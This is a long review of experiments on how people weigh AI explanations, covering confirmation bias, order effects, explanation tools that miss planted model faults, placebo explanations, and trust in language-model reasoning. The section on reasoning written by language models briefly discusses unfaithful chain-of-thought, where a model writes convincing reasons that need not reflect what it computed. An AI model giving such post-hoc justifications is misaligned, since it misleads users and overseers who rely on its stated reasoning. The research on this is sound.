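The direction of this effect is believable, but its estimated size is probably too large. The charts implied a difference of €1,265 between districts with high and low Green shares, in cities where apartments cost much more than in Chemnitz. The experts' estimates in Chemnitz differed by more than twice that amount, which is implausible if they had moved only part of the way towards the charts. Each expert priced only one apartment there, so a few extreme estimates could have changed the result a lot,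 and the result for high Green shares was not significant at the usual threshold. The spillover also did not clearly make the estimates worse, since the groups did not differ significantly in accuracy.

### Does it matter which errors come first?

If people give contrary evidence too little weight, the first evidence they see can determine what they treat as contrary. Suppose someone with no opinion, at 0.50, reads the same ten alternating explanations and gives half weight to any that conflict with her current view. She ends at 0.85 if the first explanation supports the belief and at 0.15 if it contradicts it. *First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) presents a similar economic model, in which people sometimes misread evidence against their current view as evidence for it. Psychologists also describe anchoring, in which early information pulls later judgements towards it.

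Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions*, using a system that searched cooking videos for actions and ingredients. They analysed data from 110 students, who used the system to check whether kitchen staff had followed a list of rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. Four rules involved things the system recognised well, and four involved things it often got wrong. Some students saw the system's strengths first, and others saw its weaknesses first. About half of each group could also see which video segments the system had used, what it had detected in them and its level of confidence.

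Students who saw the system's weaknesses first made fewer mistakes about the rules, but they underestimated how accurate the system was at what it did well. Explanations changed neither result. Students who saw explanations were more confident that they could predict the system's output for a given video frame, but they were right 60% of the time, the same as students without explanations and not much better than guessing.

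Fatigue or haste may explain some of the extra mistakes, because students who started with the system's strengths reached the harder rules at the end of the task. The underestimates are better evidence that first impressions matter. Students who started with the weaknesses saw the system's strengths last, just before they judged its accuracy, and still underrated them.

Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, doubt that these findings apply to people who correct a model's explanations so that developers can improve it. They point out that the students in Nourani and colleagues' study chose which videos to inspect and could not correct the system. In their own experiments, 713 people looked at blurred photographs of faces. A box on each photograph marked the part that had supposedly led a fictitious model to detect a face. Participants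 had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to the right place.

In the first experiment, 359 people saw 40 images, and the model placed 60% of the boxes correctly. Its accuracy rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for some people, fell from 80% to 40% for others, and stayed at 60% for the rest. When the model misplaced a box on a difficult image, people who had seen most of the errors early chose positions that overlapped with it by 19%, compared with 24% in the other groups. The groups gave almost identical ratings of the model's accuracy and trustworthiness.

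In the second experiment, 354 people took part in two sessions, with a supposed update to the model in between. The model's accuracy differed between groups in the first session but was the same for everyone in the second. Accuracy in the first session had no significant effect on how much people agreed with the model in the second session, or on their ratings of the model.

The two sets of results are easier to reconcile than the dispute suggests, because first impressions probably matter most when an explanation is hard to check on its own. Someone who can see a face outside the box can move the box without having an opinion about the model. An opinion matters more when people have to decide whether a search has missed something in videos they haven't watched. Similarly, in Pesenti and colleagues' experiment, the order of errors affected agreement only on difficult images.

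### When discounting a surprise is reasonable

Discounting an explanation that contradicts one's beliefs can be reasonable, because a surprising explanation may mean that something is wrong with the model or the tool. In *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, Koehler (1993) found that science graduate students, and practising scientists on opposite sides of a controversy, judged research reports more favourably when the reports agreed with their beliefs. He argued that this could be defensible on Bayesian grounds.

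Suppose a loan officer is 95% sure that missed payments raise the risk of default. She thinks there is an 80% chance that the model and its explanation tool are working properly, in which case the chart shows the true direction of the effect. Otherwise the direction is random. In 1,000 such situations:

| | Chart agrees with her | Chart contradicts her |
|---|---|---|
| She is right, system works | 760 | 0 |
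| She is right, system faulty | 95 | 95 |
| She is wrong, system works | 0 | 40 |
| She is wrong, system faulty | 5 | 5 |

If the chart contradicts her, the chance that the system works falls from 80% to 29% (40 in 140). If the chart agrees with her, the chance rises to 88%. She is therefore right to think worse of a chart that contradicts her, and the lower ratings found by Koehler and by Masnick and Zimmerman need not be irrational.

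Her belief should still fall a good deal, from 95% to 68%, because she is right about missed payments in only 95 of the 140 contradicting charts. Doubt about the system doesn't justify the drift from 0.70 to 0.93 in the earlier example either. If a source is equally likely to err in either direction, five signals for a belief and five against are just as probable whether the belief is true or false, so the signals should leave the belief at 0.70, however unreliable the source is. For the same reason, Koehler's argument can excuse the students in the death-penalty experiment for criticising the study they disliked, but it doesn't explain why reading one study on each side should make their views more extreme.

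The situation is different if a source errs more often in one direction. When two features carry similar information, a model may rely on one and barely use the other, so a short bar is weaker evidence that a feature is uninformative than a long bar is that it is informative. That could justify people's continued belief after the investment game that agreeableness matters. However, they gave it less weight while they could see the bars, which is odd if they had judged the short bars uninformative.

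The objection is strongest against Bauer and colleagues' second experiment. They argue that a Bayesian would give an explanation the same weight whether or not it agreed with an earlier belief. This is true if people know how reliable the explanations are. If they don't, they should give less weight to values far from what they expect, because those are more likely to be mistakes. An expert who thinks a balcony adds €500 can reasonably learn from a SHAP value of €700 and suspect an error if the value is −€2,000. Bauer and colleagues sorted explanations by sign alone, and values with the opposite sign will usually be further from the earlier belief. A fairer test would compare confirming and contrary explanations equally far from that belief. The working paper that preceded the study (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2021) reported that trust in the AI's accuracy affected how much people changed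 their beliefs, which also fits the idea that people were judging how reliable the source was.

In the investment game, people who saw explanations overruled the AI because a bar in its own explanation agreed with them. Distrust of the AI doesn't account for this, since people with and without explanations expected it to be about equally accurate (71.8% and 70.6%).

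## Trust in explanation tools that miss faults

A surprising chart deserves less weight when the model or the tool is unreliable, but few users know how reliable their tools are. Data scientists ought to know better than most, since they use explanation tools to find faults in models before anyone relies on them. Kaur and colleagues tested how well data scientists use GAM and SHAP charts to find such faults. Before the survey in which half the participants saw rearranged feature names, the researchers watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model.

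### Six planted problems

The researchers first interviewed six data scientists about problems they commonly face, then built those problems into the census data or into the questions they asked about it. Each of the 11 participants received the data, a trained model, a printed tutorial and either GAM or SHAP charts.

| Problem | How the researchers planted it | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Overwrote the ages of some high earners with 38 | 4 of 11 |
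| Duplicate categories | Gave federal employees three different labels | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Included education twice, in two forms | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Sorted weekly working hours into four arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| Outdated data | Asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few cases to learn from | Asked how to improve the model on the basis of 20 errors | 8 of 11 |

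The researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion, or wanting more tests, as finding a problem. Even so, participants found only 2.5 of the six problems on average. Most of their successes were on the last two, where the question pointed to the problem. Participants had to notice the first four for themselves, and they did so only 11 times out of a possible 44, an average of one per person.

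Participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7, and their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0. The second rating may be justified, because even the odd spike at 38 was faithful to the model.

The participants' comments are better evidence of overtrust. One saw the spike and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a separate statistical test on age, got the same result as SHAP and concluded, "All's good!" But the test used the same altered data, so it was likely to agree with the chart. Two participants instead lost faith in the tools. One of them realised they had misread the SHAP values and wanted to go back over all their answers.

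Everyone in the study had charts when looking for the problems, so we can't tell whether the tools made people less careful. In the 2024 experiment on satisficing, which Kaur also led, people without an explanation tool answered more questions correctly than people with one.

Baghele (2021), in *Understanding Data Scientists’ use of Explainability and Interpretability tools*, repeated the study with ten data scientists for a master's thesis with the Dutch bank ING. This time the data concerned credit risk, and participants found an average of two of the seven problems. Nine of the ten remarked on a spike like the one at 38, but only one noticed the duplicate categories. Participants were much more cautious about the model, rating their willingness to deploy it at 2.85 out of 7. Some wanted to check the explanations with colleagues on the business side first.

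Baghele saw little misuse of the tools, and concluded that people more often noticed something odd but didn't follow it up. One participant asked why a curve jumped, then gave the top rating of 7 both for understanding the explanation and for finding it reasonable. Kaur and colleagues classed the very similar comment about age 38 as misuse, so some of the apparent disagreement between the two studies comes from how they labelled similar behaviour.

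### Reasons for trusting the model

Rearranging the feature names in the charts lowered survey participants' confidence in the model, but they still rated it about as ready for deployment as people who saw the true charts did. They were also no more likely to voice suspicions about the data, the model or the tool. Only about 50 people saw each version of the charts, so the survey could have missed modest differences. About two thirds of all participants rated the model above the middle of the seven-point scale for deployment.

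Participants in the two studies gave several kinds of reason for their trust:

- Some relied on the tool's popularity. One said that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right".
- Others were impressed by the charts themselves. One wrote that they made it "easy to make effective judgments".
- Many told a story that fitted the chart. One person approved of the model for predicting higher incomes for widowed people, who "are more likely to inherit assets".
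- Some went by their experience with other models and by how good the performance figures looked.

Some of these reasons have merit. If thousands of people use a tool, somebody has probably found its worst bugs, though that doesn't help users find errors in their own data. It is also sensible to look at performance figures. These would be the same whatever the names on the bars, so people who relied on them had no reason to lower their deployment ratings. However, the planted error in the ages may have made the model look more accurate than it was, because an age of 38 partly revealed the answer.

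Few participants understood what the charts measured. The researchers asked them to describe the score axis on each of three types of chart.

| Description of the score axis | One person's prediction | Effect of one feature | Overall ranking of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Partly accurate | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| Only repeated the axis title | 23.4% | 43.0% | 48.2% |
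| Showed no understanding | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48.0% |

People in the last row often thought the scores were the model's predictions or the true answers. The percentages seem to leave out part of the sample, since no whole number of people out of 197 rounds to 1.9%. Defining the units is a stricter test than using the chart, because people can know that a longer bar means a larger influence without being able to say what the bar measures. GAM users read their charts more accurately than SHAP users and found the task less demanding.

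Participants who had worked with machine learning for longer were a little more cautious, and tended to rate both the explanations (a correlation of −0.17) and the model (−0.27) as less reasonable. The paper calls these correlations strong, but experience accounts for about 3% of the variation in the first rating and 7% in the second. The paper also reports a p-value below 0.01 for the smaller correlation, but a standard two-sided test with 197 people gives about 0.02, so the evidence for it is weaker than the paper suggests.

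In a separate regression, people with more experience also gave lower deployment ratings. The researchers had not registered any of these analyses in advance, and the pattern had clear exceptions. One participant with two months' experience worried about the spike in age, while another with four years' experience saw no "red flags" in the rearranged charts.

### Saliency maps that ignore the model

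Even a careful reader can't catch a fault that leaves no trace in the explanation. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on the model at all. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer at a time starting from the output layer, and drew a new map at each step. By the end, everything the model had learnt was gone, so a map that still looked the same couldn't be showing what the model had learnt.

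The two methods that passed were GradCAM and the plain gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Guided BackProp, a version of the gradient that discards negative values as it works back through the network, produced nearly the same map whatever the weights were. So did Guided GradCAM, which combines GradCAM with Guided BackProp.

In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new models until they had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. These models did no better than chance on new images. Guided BackProp's map of a handwritten digit still marked most of the digit as evidence for the model's answer. The researchers compared such maps to the output of an edge detector, software that traces outlines in a picture without using a trained model.

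Some other methods gave mixed results. One of them, gradient × input, multiplies each pixel's brightness by the gradient at that pixel. Here is how it would work for four pixels from a picture of a white digit on a black background, with invented numbers:

| Pixel | Brightness | Gradient, trained model | Map, trained model | Gradient, random weights | Map, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
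| Background | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Digit | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 | −0.5 | −0.45 |
| Digit | 0.8 | −0.4 | −0.32 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| Background | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

The background scores zero in both maps because its brightness is zero, so the digit's shape appears no matter how useless the model is. The only evidence of a fault is that the digit's scores have changed sign, and a map that shows only the size of each score hides this.

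The experiments followed the same pattern. With gradient × input and the similar integrated gradients method, people could still make out a bird after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network, even though the rank correlation between the old and new signed scores had dropped to about zero.

Later work has made it less clear which tools fail. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the weight test's result depends on the images used. The paper used tasks in which each image contained more than one object but only one object determined the label. On these tasks, Guided BackProp highlighted the right object for the trained model and gave a visibly different map for a random one. It therefore passed the modified test, as the plain gradient did.

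*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) compared eight methods and found that explanations from those that leave the gradients unmodified, including a version of SHAP for neural networks, change when the model's weights are randomized. A loan officer's SHAP chart should pass this check too, because its bars have to add up to the model's score, and random weights would change the score.

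Other researchers have applied both tests to models that locate objects in pictures, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023). Developers also cite the weight test as evidence that their own tools work. The maps in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) changed a great deal when the researchers randomised the weights, and the paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are "what the model sees". That conclusion is too strong, because a tool that converted the weights into a pattern of random dots would also pass. The test can detect a map that doesn't depend on the model, but it can't establish that a map is faithful.

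Similar doubts apply to tools that look for meaningful features inside language models. In 2025, Heap and colleagues reported finding readable features in untrained language models. If they are right, people's ability to make sense of a feature is weak evidence that the model learnt it.

### Cues that nobody is looking for

A map can depend on the model and still fail to reveal the model's faults. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied spurious cues, which predict the right answer in the training data but have no real connection to it. For example, they pasted a hospital's tag onto the hand X-rays of all the children who had not reached puberty, then trained a model to judge bone age from the X-rays.

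A model counted as faulty if it switched to the answer "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time when the researchers added the tag to other X-rays, and as sound if it switched less than 10% of the time. The researchers also used a striped pattern and a blurred background as cues, and repeated the exercise with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

When an image contained the tag, a faulty model's saliency maps usually highlighted it. Guided BackProp, which had failed the tests in 2018, did this best. This helps people who already suspect the tag and know to check images that contain it. The researchers concluded that people who look only at images without the tag would get no clear warning. Blur was hard to detect even for someone looking for it.

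The maps also raised false alarms. The researchers scored how closely each map resembled an ideal map that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical and unrelated images score close to 0. These are the scores for photographs of dogs with the tag added:

| | Faulty model, which relies on the tag | Sound model, which ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
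| Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided BackProp | 0.88 | 0.81 |

With the plain gradient, the sound model's maps pointed to the tag slightly more than the faulty model's did. Someone who used these maps to check whether a model relied on the tag would have trouble telling the two models apart. The difference was larger for hand X-rays.

The researchers also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated whether they would recommend deploying a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some were warned about possible spurious cues. The median ratings were as follows.

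| | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues stress that only people who had both the warning and the concept scores rejected the faulty model. The ratings are a little more encouraging. Without a warning, people who saw only predictions rated the two models equally, while people who saw a saliency map or concept scores rated the faulty one a point lower. But their median rating for it was still 3, the middle of the scale, and a bank under pressure to launch a model would probably not delay the launch over that rating.

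Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected to how the 2022 study scored the explanations. They made one set of artificial maps that marked a cue perfectly and another of noise. The study's measure for unknown cues gave the two sets nearly the same score (0.991 and 0.996), so it could hardly distinguish a perfect tool from a useless one.

Cardozo and colleagues proposed replacing the user with a second AI model. For each cue, they trained 100 image classifiers that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They then trained the second model to tell from an explanation which kind of classifier it came from, and tested it on classifiers it had not encountered. With integrated gradients maps of simple computer-drawn shapes, the second model was right 72–83% of the time on one dataset and 99–100% on another, compared with 50% for guessing. On the second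 dataset, it did almost as well with pictures that lacked the cue and belonged to a class unrelated to the cue, although the researchers could see nothing in those maps that would have alerted a person.

The maps therefore contain more information about faults than people can see in them. This only partly answers the 2022 study, because the second model was trained on the explanations of 140 classifiers, with the faulty ones labelled, so the cue was not really unknown. A bank could build such a detector for faults it has seen before, but faults it has never thought of would still be a problem.

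### What a clean result is worth

A check that misses faults can still be useful if people allow for what it misses. Suppose that 30% of a bank's models are faulty. When an analyst examines the models with an explanation tool, she flags 40% of the faulty ones and 10% of the sound ones. For 1,000 models:

| | Flagged | Clean result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Sound | 70 | 630 | 700 |

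chance of a fault after a clean result = 180 ÷ (180 + 630) = 22%

The clean result has lowered the chance of a fault from 30% to 22%. If the analyst believes that she catches 95% of faults, she will expect only 15 faulty models to get through:

believed chance of a fault = 15 ÷ (15 + 630) = 2.3%

If the bank deploys all 810 models with clean results, she will expect about 19 of them to be faulty, when the true number is 180.

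The 40% catch rate depends on both the tool and the analyst. If the charts reveal 80% of faults and she notices half of those, she catches 40%. Better software alone can't raise the rate above 50%. In the first study by Kaur and colleagues, people noticed only a quarter of the problems in the data. The next table shows how the catch rate affects the value of a clean result when the share of faulty models and the false alarm rate stay the same.

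| Faults caught | Chance of a fault after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 25% | 26% |
| 40% | 22% |
| 70% | 12.5% |
| 95% | 2.3% |

A second check helps less than people might think. If another analyst with the same catch rate used a different tool and made mistakes independently of the first, two clean results would leave a 16% chance of a fault. Bringing that chance below 5% would take six such checks. Real checks are unlikely to be independent, since many saliency methods use the same gradients and many analysts share the same assumptions.

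The analyst could try to find her mistake by counting flags. If she caught 95% of faults, she would flag about 355 of the 1,000 models, but she flags only 190. However, she might decide that the bank's models are better than she had thought, because with a 95% catch rate she would also flag about 190 if only 11% of the models were faulty. To learn her true catch rate, she needs models with known faults, such as the ones these researchers built.

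### Explanations with nothing behind them

People may overestimate a tool because merely having an explanation makes a system seem more competent. Researchers have tested this idea with explanations unrelated to how the system reached its answer. In an early example, Eiband and colleagues (2019) used "placebic" explanations, which convey no information. According to *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023), their study showed that such explanations can affect trust about as much as real ones.

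In *Explaining the Unexplainable*, Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024) ran an online experiment with 162 people, using questions that laypeople can't easily answer. Participants decided whether someone had a high risk of stroke, whether it would rain the next day, or whether water was safe to drink. In each of eight cases, they made a prediction, saw the system's prediction and chose whether to change their own. The system made its predictions at random, and the researchers selected cases so that it was right half the time.

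One group also saw explanations. A separate program looked up similar cases in the data and, if enough of them had the predicted outcome, reported the percentage. For example, it reported that 86.36% of people with similar values had a low risk of stroke. If too few similar cases matched the prediction, the program instead listed the features that would have to change for the system to predict something else, although the system did not use any features.

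People given explanations switched from their own prediction to the system's more often than people without them. Among those with no confidence in their first prediction, the switching rate estimated from the researchers' statistical model was 87% with explanations and 71% without. Among the most confident, the estimated rates were 14% and 10%. The overall effect is uncertain, with an odds ratio of 2.18 and a 95% confidence interval from 1.04 to 4.56. People given explanations were also more confident in their final predictions and said they trusted the system more.

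The researchers expected explanations to have more influence on people who were unsure of themselves, but found no significant difference. They also expected explanations to strengthen confirmation bias, which they measured as the extra confidence people had when the system agreed with them. People were much more confident after agreement, but explanations did not clearly increase this effect, and their estimated influence on it was slightly negative. The extra confidence may not be a bias, because participants didn't know that the system was guessing, and it is reasonable to feel surer when an apparently competent source agrees with you.

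The explanations carried some information, since the percentages came from real data. Across the experiment's 12 cases, the system was right in four of the six where the explanation gave a percentage and two of the six where it listed features to change. People could have gained a little by following only the predictions that came with percentages. The experiment also had no group with faithful explanations, so it can't show whether people would have been more careful with those.

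Spillner and colleagues found no such effect on decisions. Eighty people judged whether each of ten old Eurovision Song Contest entries had come first or last, after reading the lyrics and hearing 20 seconds of the song. They then saw the predictions of a fictitious AI, which was right half the time. Forty also saw an explanation of each prediction, written by ChatGPT, which the researchers had told to treat a randomly chosen line of the lyrics as the main reason for the prediction.

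| | No explanation | Made-up explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer when it disagreed | 8% | 8% |
| Gave up a right answer when the AI disagreed | 9% | 7% |
| People who switched at least once | 10 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| Median trust score (−2 to 2) | −0.55 | −0.22 |

None of the differences in behaviour was significant. The higher trust score in the group with explanations is weak evidence too, since only 31 people completed that questionnaire.

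People in both groups switched so rarely that the explanations could make little difference. Both experiments asked people for their own answers first, so commitment to those answers can't by itself explain why people switched so much less here. A more likely reason is that the Eurovision task was easier. Participants had heard the songs, and they were right about two thirds of the time before they saw the AI's predictions. People judging the safety of drinking water from a list of chemical measurements had much less to help them decide.

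The Eurovision participants may have resisted the advice without noticing what was wrong with the explanations. Only two of the 23 who commented on the explanations called them implausible. Some explanations mentioned things like the singer's "emotive delivery", although the researchers had told participants that the AI worked only from the artist's name, the country and the lyrics. No participant pointed out this contradiction.

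## Reasons and reasoning written by language models

The made-up Eurovision explanations were easy to produce because a language model can write reasons for almost any conclusion. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) gave models the answer and asked for "clear, convincing step-by-step reasoning" towards it, to get examples of reasoning that merely justifies an answer. The bars in a SHAP chart have to add up to the model's score, but nothing comparable ties a paragraph of prose to what the model computed.

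Prose is also much easier to read. A loan officer may not know what the axis of a SHAP chart measures, but she can follow the claim that an applicant's repayments would take up 45% of his income. Her colleagues also give their reasons in words, so she may judge the text as she would a colleague's argument, partly by how detailed and confident it sounds.

### Before or after the answer

A language model writes its output piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it. If the model gives its answer first and its reasons afterwards, those reasons can't have influenced the answer, so they are at best a correct reconstruction of how the model reached it.

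A reasoning trace is the intermediate text, visible to the user, that a model writes before its answer. The trace can influence the answer because the model has it available when it answers. But the model might have given the same answer whatever the trace said, and something the trace never mentions may have influenced both the trace and the answer.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary of the trace, so many users see neither kind of text. A summary can omit parts of the trace, which may itself be incomplete.

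### Length and tone

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people in the US estimate how likely a model's answers were to be right. Each person read 40 exam or trivia questions with the model's answers and explanations. Most knew too little about the subjects to check the answers themselves.

The researchers measured how well people told right answers from wrong ones, using the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The 122 people who saw the models' usual explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78, so the explanations failed to convey much of the information in those probabilities.

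Another 179 people saw explanations of three lengths. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest gave only the model's level of confidence. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest. If they had been checking the extra details, they should have become better at spotting errors, although it is reasonable to expect a model that can supply details to be right more often.

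Wording also had a strong effect. People believed answers introduced with "I am sure" more than those introduced with "I am not sure". The researchers had assigned these phrases regardless of how sure the model was, but the participants could not have known this.

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) found that a confident tone made people less likely to report errors in a model's reasoning. Each of 800 crowd workers read a model's reasoning about whether the behaviour in an illustrated scenario was morally acceptable, then said whether the reasoning contained an error. Phrases such as "without doubt" lowered the odds of reporting an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording. The confident tone did not increase agreement with the verdict or trust in the system. However, the analysis also counts errors that people reported in sound reasoning, so the tone may have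 made them more reluctant to report errors without making them read less carefully.

### Answers with and without reasons

Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave a rationale with every answer, so their experiments couldn't show what the rationale added. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) varied the answer and the explanation separately. The researchers gave 308 US adults eight hard factual questions, each with two possible answers. A fictional chatbot called Theta answered half of them correctly. Its answers came with or without an explanation, and with or without links to sources.

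The researchers generated the explanations for both right and wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why the given answer was correct. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

| | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations raised agreement by about nine percentage points when Theta was right and seven when it was wrong, averaged over answers with and without sources. Without sources, people rated the justifications as equally good, at 5.52 out of 7 when Theta was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. We would expect this if people were responding to the presence of a fluent explanation, though they had little knowledge to check it against.

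Sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. But participants opened a link only about a quarter of the times they could have, and 189 of the 308 never opened one.

Explanations still made people slightly more accurate overall. Without sources, accuracy rose from 44.5% to 47.7%, because people gained more from following right answers than they lost from following wrong ones. The gain would be larger with a more accurate chatbot, even if nobody read its explanations critically.

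### Knowledge that only the user has

People often know something that the AI does not. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 people acted as hiring managers and made a decision about each of 40 candidates, before and after seeing an AI's recommendation. For the first 20, they had the same information as the AI, a rating of each candidate's education and experience. For the other 20, they also had a rating of personality fit, which had the most weight in the formula that determined the right decision. The researchers told them that the AI didn't have this rating.

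One group saw no reasoning, the second saw one line of reasoning that led to the recommendation, and the third saw three lines that all led to the same conclusion.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, extra information | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Rise in accuracy with the extra information (points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

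Reasoning increased agreement most when people had the extra information. By then they knew that the AI's argument couldn't account for personality fit, so more of them should have overruled it. This suggests that the presence of reasoning persuaded people more than its content did. The text also appeared at 20 words a second, several times faster than most people read.

The brief and longer versions had almost the same effect, unlike in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. Perhaps this was because even the brief version gave a complete line of reasoning. Both versions also began with the same argument, and some people may have stopped reading there.

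The claim that reasoning "crowds out" human knowledge is based on the last row of the table. Each figure in that row is the change from the first half of the experiment to the second. Reasoning had already modestly improved people's decisions in the first half, so part of the smaller rise comes from a better starting point. The smaller rise doesn't mean that these groups made worse decisions in the second half.

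### Reasoning traces and self-assessment

*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether traces help people solve problems and judge their own performance. The researchers gave 559 people in the US ten logic problems of the kind used in law school admission tests. Participants had to ask a chatbot at least one question about each problem and could ask as many as they liked. One group received only answers, another saw a summary of the model's reasoning along with each answer, and a third saw the full trace and then clicked a button to reveal the answer. The researchers chose the ten problems so that the models got five right.

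| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' estimate of their own score | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

Summaries raised trust without improving performance. This is the cleanest comparison, because both groups used the same model, GPT-5.

The lower scores with full traces are harder to interpret, because this group used a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, instead of GPT-5. The researchers had matched the two models' scores on the ten problems, but GPT-5 may still have given better answers to follow-up questions. The groups also differed in the delay before the answer, although Fernandes and colleagues had expected the delay to encourage people to think for themselves.

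The paper stresses that people who saw full traces overestimated themselves the most. They solved fewer problems than people who saw only answers, but the two groups' estimates of their own performance were almost identical. The gap was larger because people with traces didn't notice that they had done worse, not because the traces made them think they had done better.

Participants' descriptions of how they worked give some idea of how many checked the model's answers. About 21% of people with full traces and 29% of those with summaries said they worked out their own answer and compared it with the model's. In the full-trace group, 35% said they mainly took the model's answers and 31% said they used its reasoning as a guide. One participant wrote that they "just followed exactly what it suggested", and another complained that the responses were "so incredibly long".

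These are people's own accounts, and better evidence is hard to find. Reading time is not conclusive. In a small group that saw explanations in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), longer times went with lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.54). Records of everyday chatbot use show what users say next but little about what they privately believe or decide, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out.

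### When the text reveals the error

A written explanation gives a reader much more to check than a bare answer does, and sometimes the error is visible in the text. In one of Theta's explanations, the chatbot claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves like this. Participants found the right answer 30.3% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 16.7% when it was consistent, and otherwise accepted the chatbot's wrong answer.

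The contradictions probably helped, but mostly by undoing the harm from having an explanation. People who saw no explanation accepted about 73% of the wrong answers. The researchers also did not assign the contradictions at random, so those three questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

In an earlier part of the study, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT. One asked whether Tesla launched its first car before Dropbox was founded, and noticed that ChatGPT first dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006. An answer of only "before" or "after" would not have shown this inconsistency. After three more rounds of questions about the individual facts, this person reached the right answer.

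Park and colleagues provide stronger evidence that people can read reasoning critically, because they inserted the errors themselves. People reported an error in 69% of the texts with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, compared with 16% of the sound texts. They also trusted the system less when the reasoning was flawed. On a seven-point scale, they rated their trust at 2.33 for contradictions and 2.22 for invented details, compared with 3.23 for sound reasoning. Flaws therefore affected trust, although Park and colleagues write in their abstract that users often equate trust with agreeing with the outcome "regardless of flaws" in the reasoning. However, people answered the question about errors before rating their trust, which may have prompted them to look for errors.

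Participants were worse at noticing missing steps. Only 39% reported an error when the researchers had removed an important premise or step, and trust hardly fell. Omissions were also the most common fault in the reasoning that Park and colleagues collected from real models.

Reasoning traces may help even people who cannot check the answer. Palod and colleagues asked 125 high-school graduates to judge a model's answers to very hard science and mathematics problems, and paid them 25 cents for each correct judgement. Half of the answers were wrong. The table's acceptance rates for wrong answers are derived from other figures in the paper.

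| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Reasons for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Reasons for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

The paper's figures are more favourable to traces than its conclusion that they are "persuasive but not informative". Traces raised the acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by only two, and people judged as many answers correctly with traces as with arguments for and against the answer. With 25 people in each group, all the differences in the last column could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that traces helped, but it gives no good reason to think they did harm.

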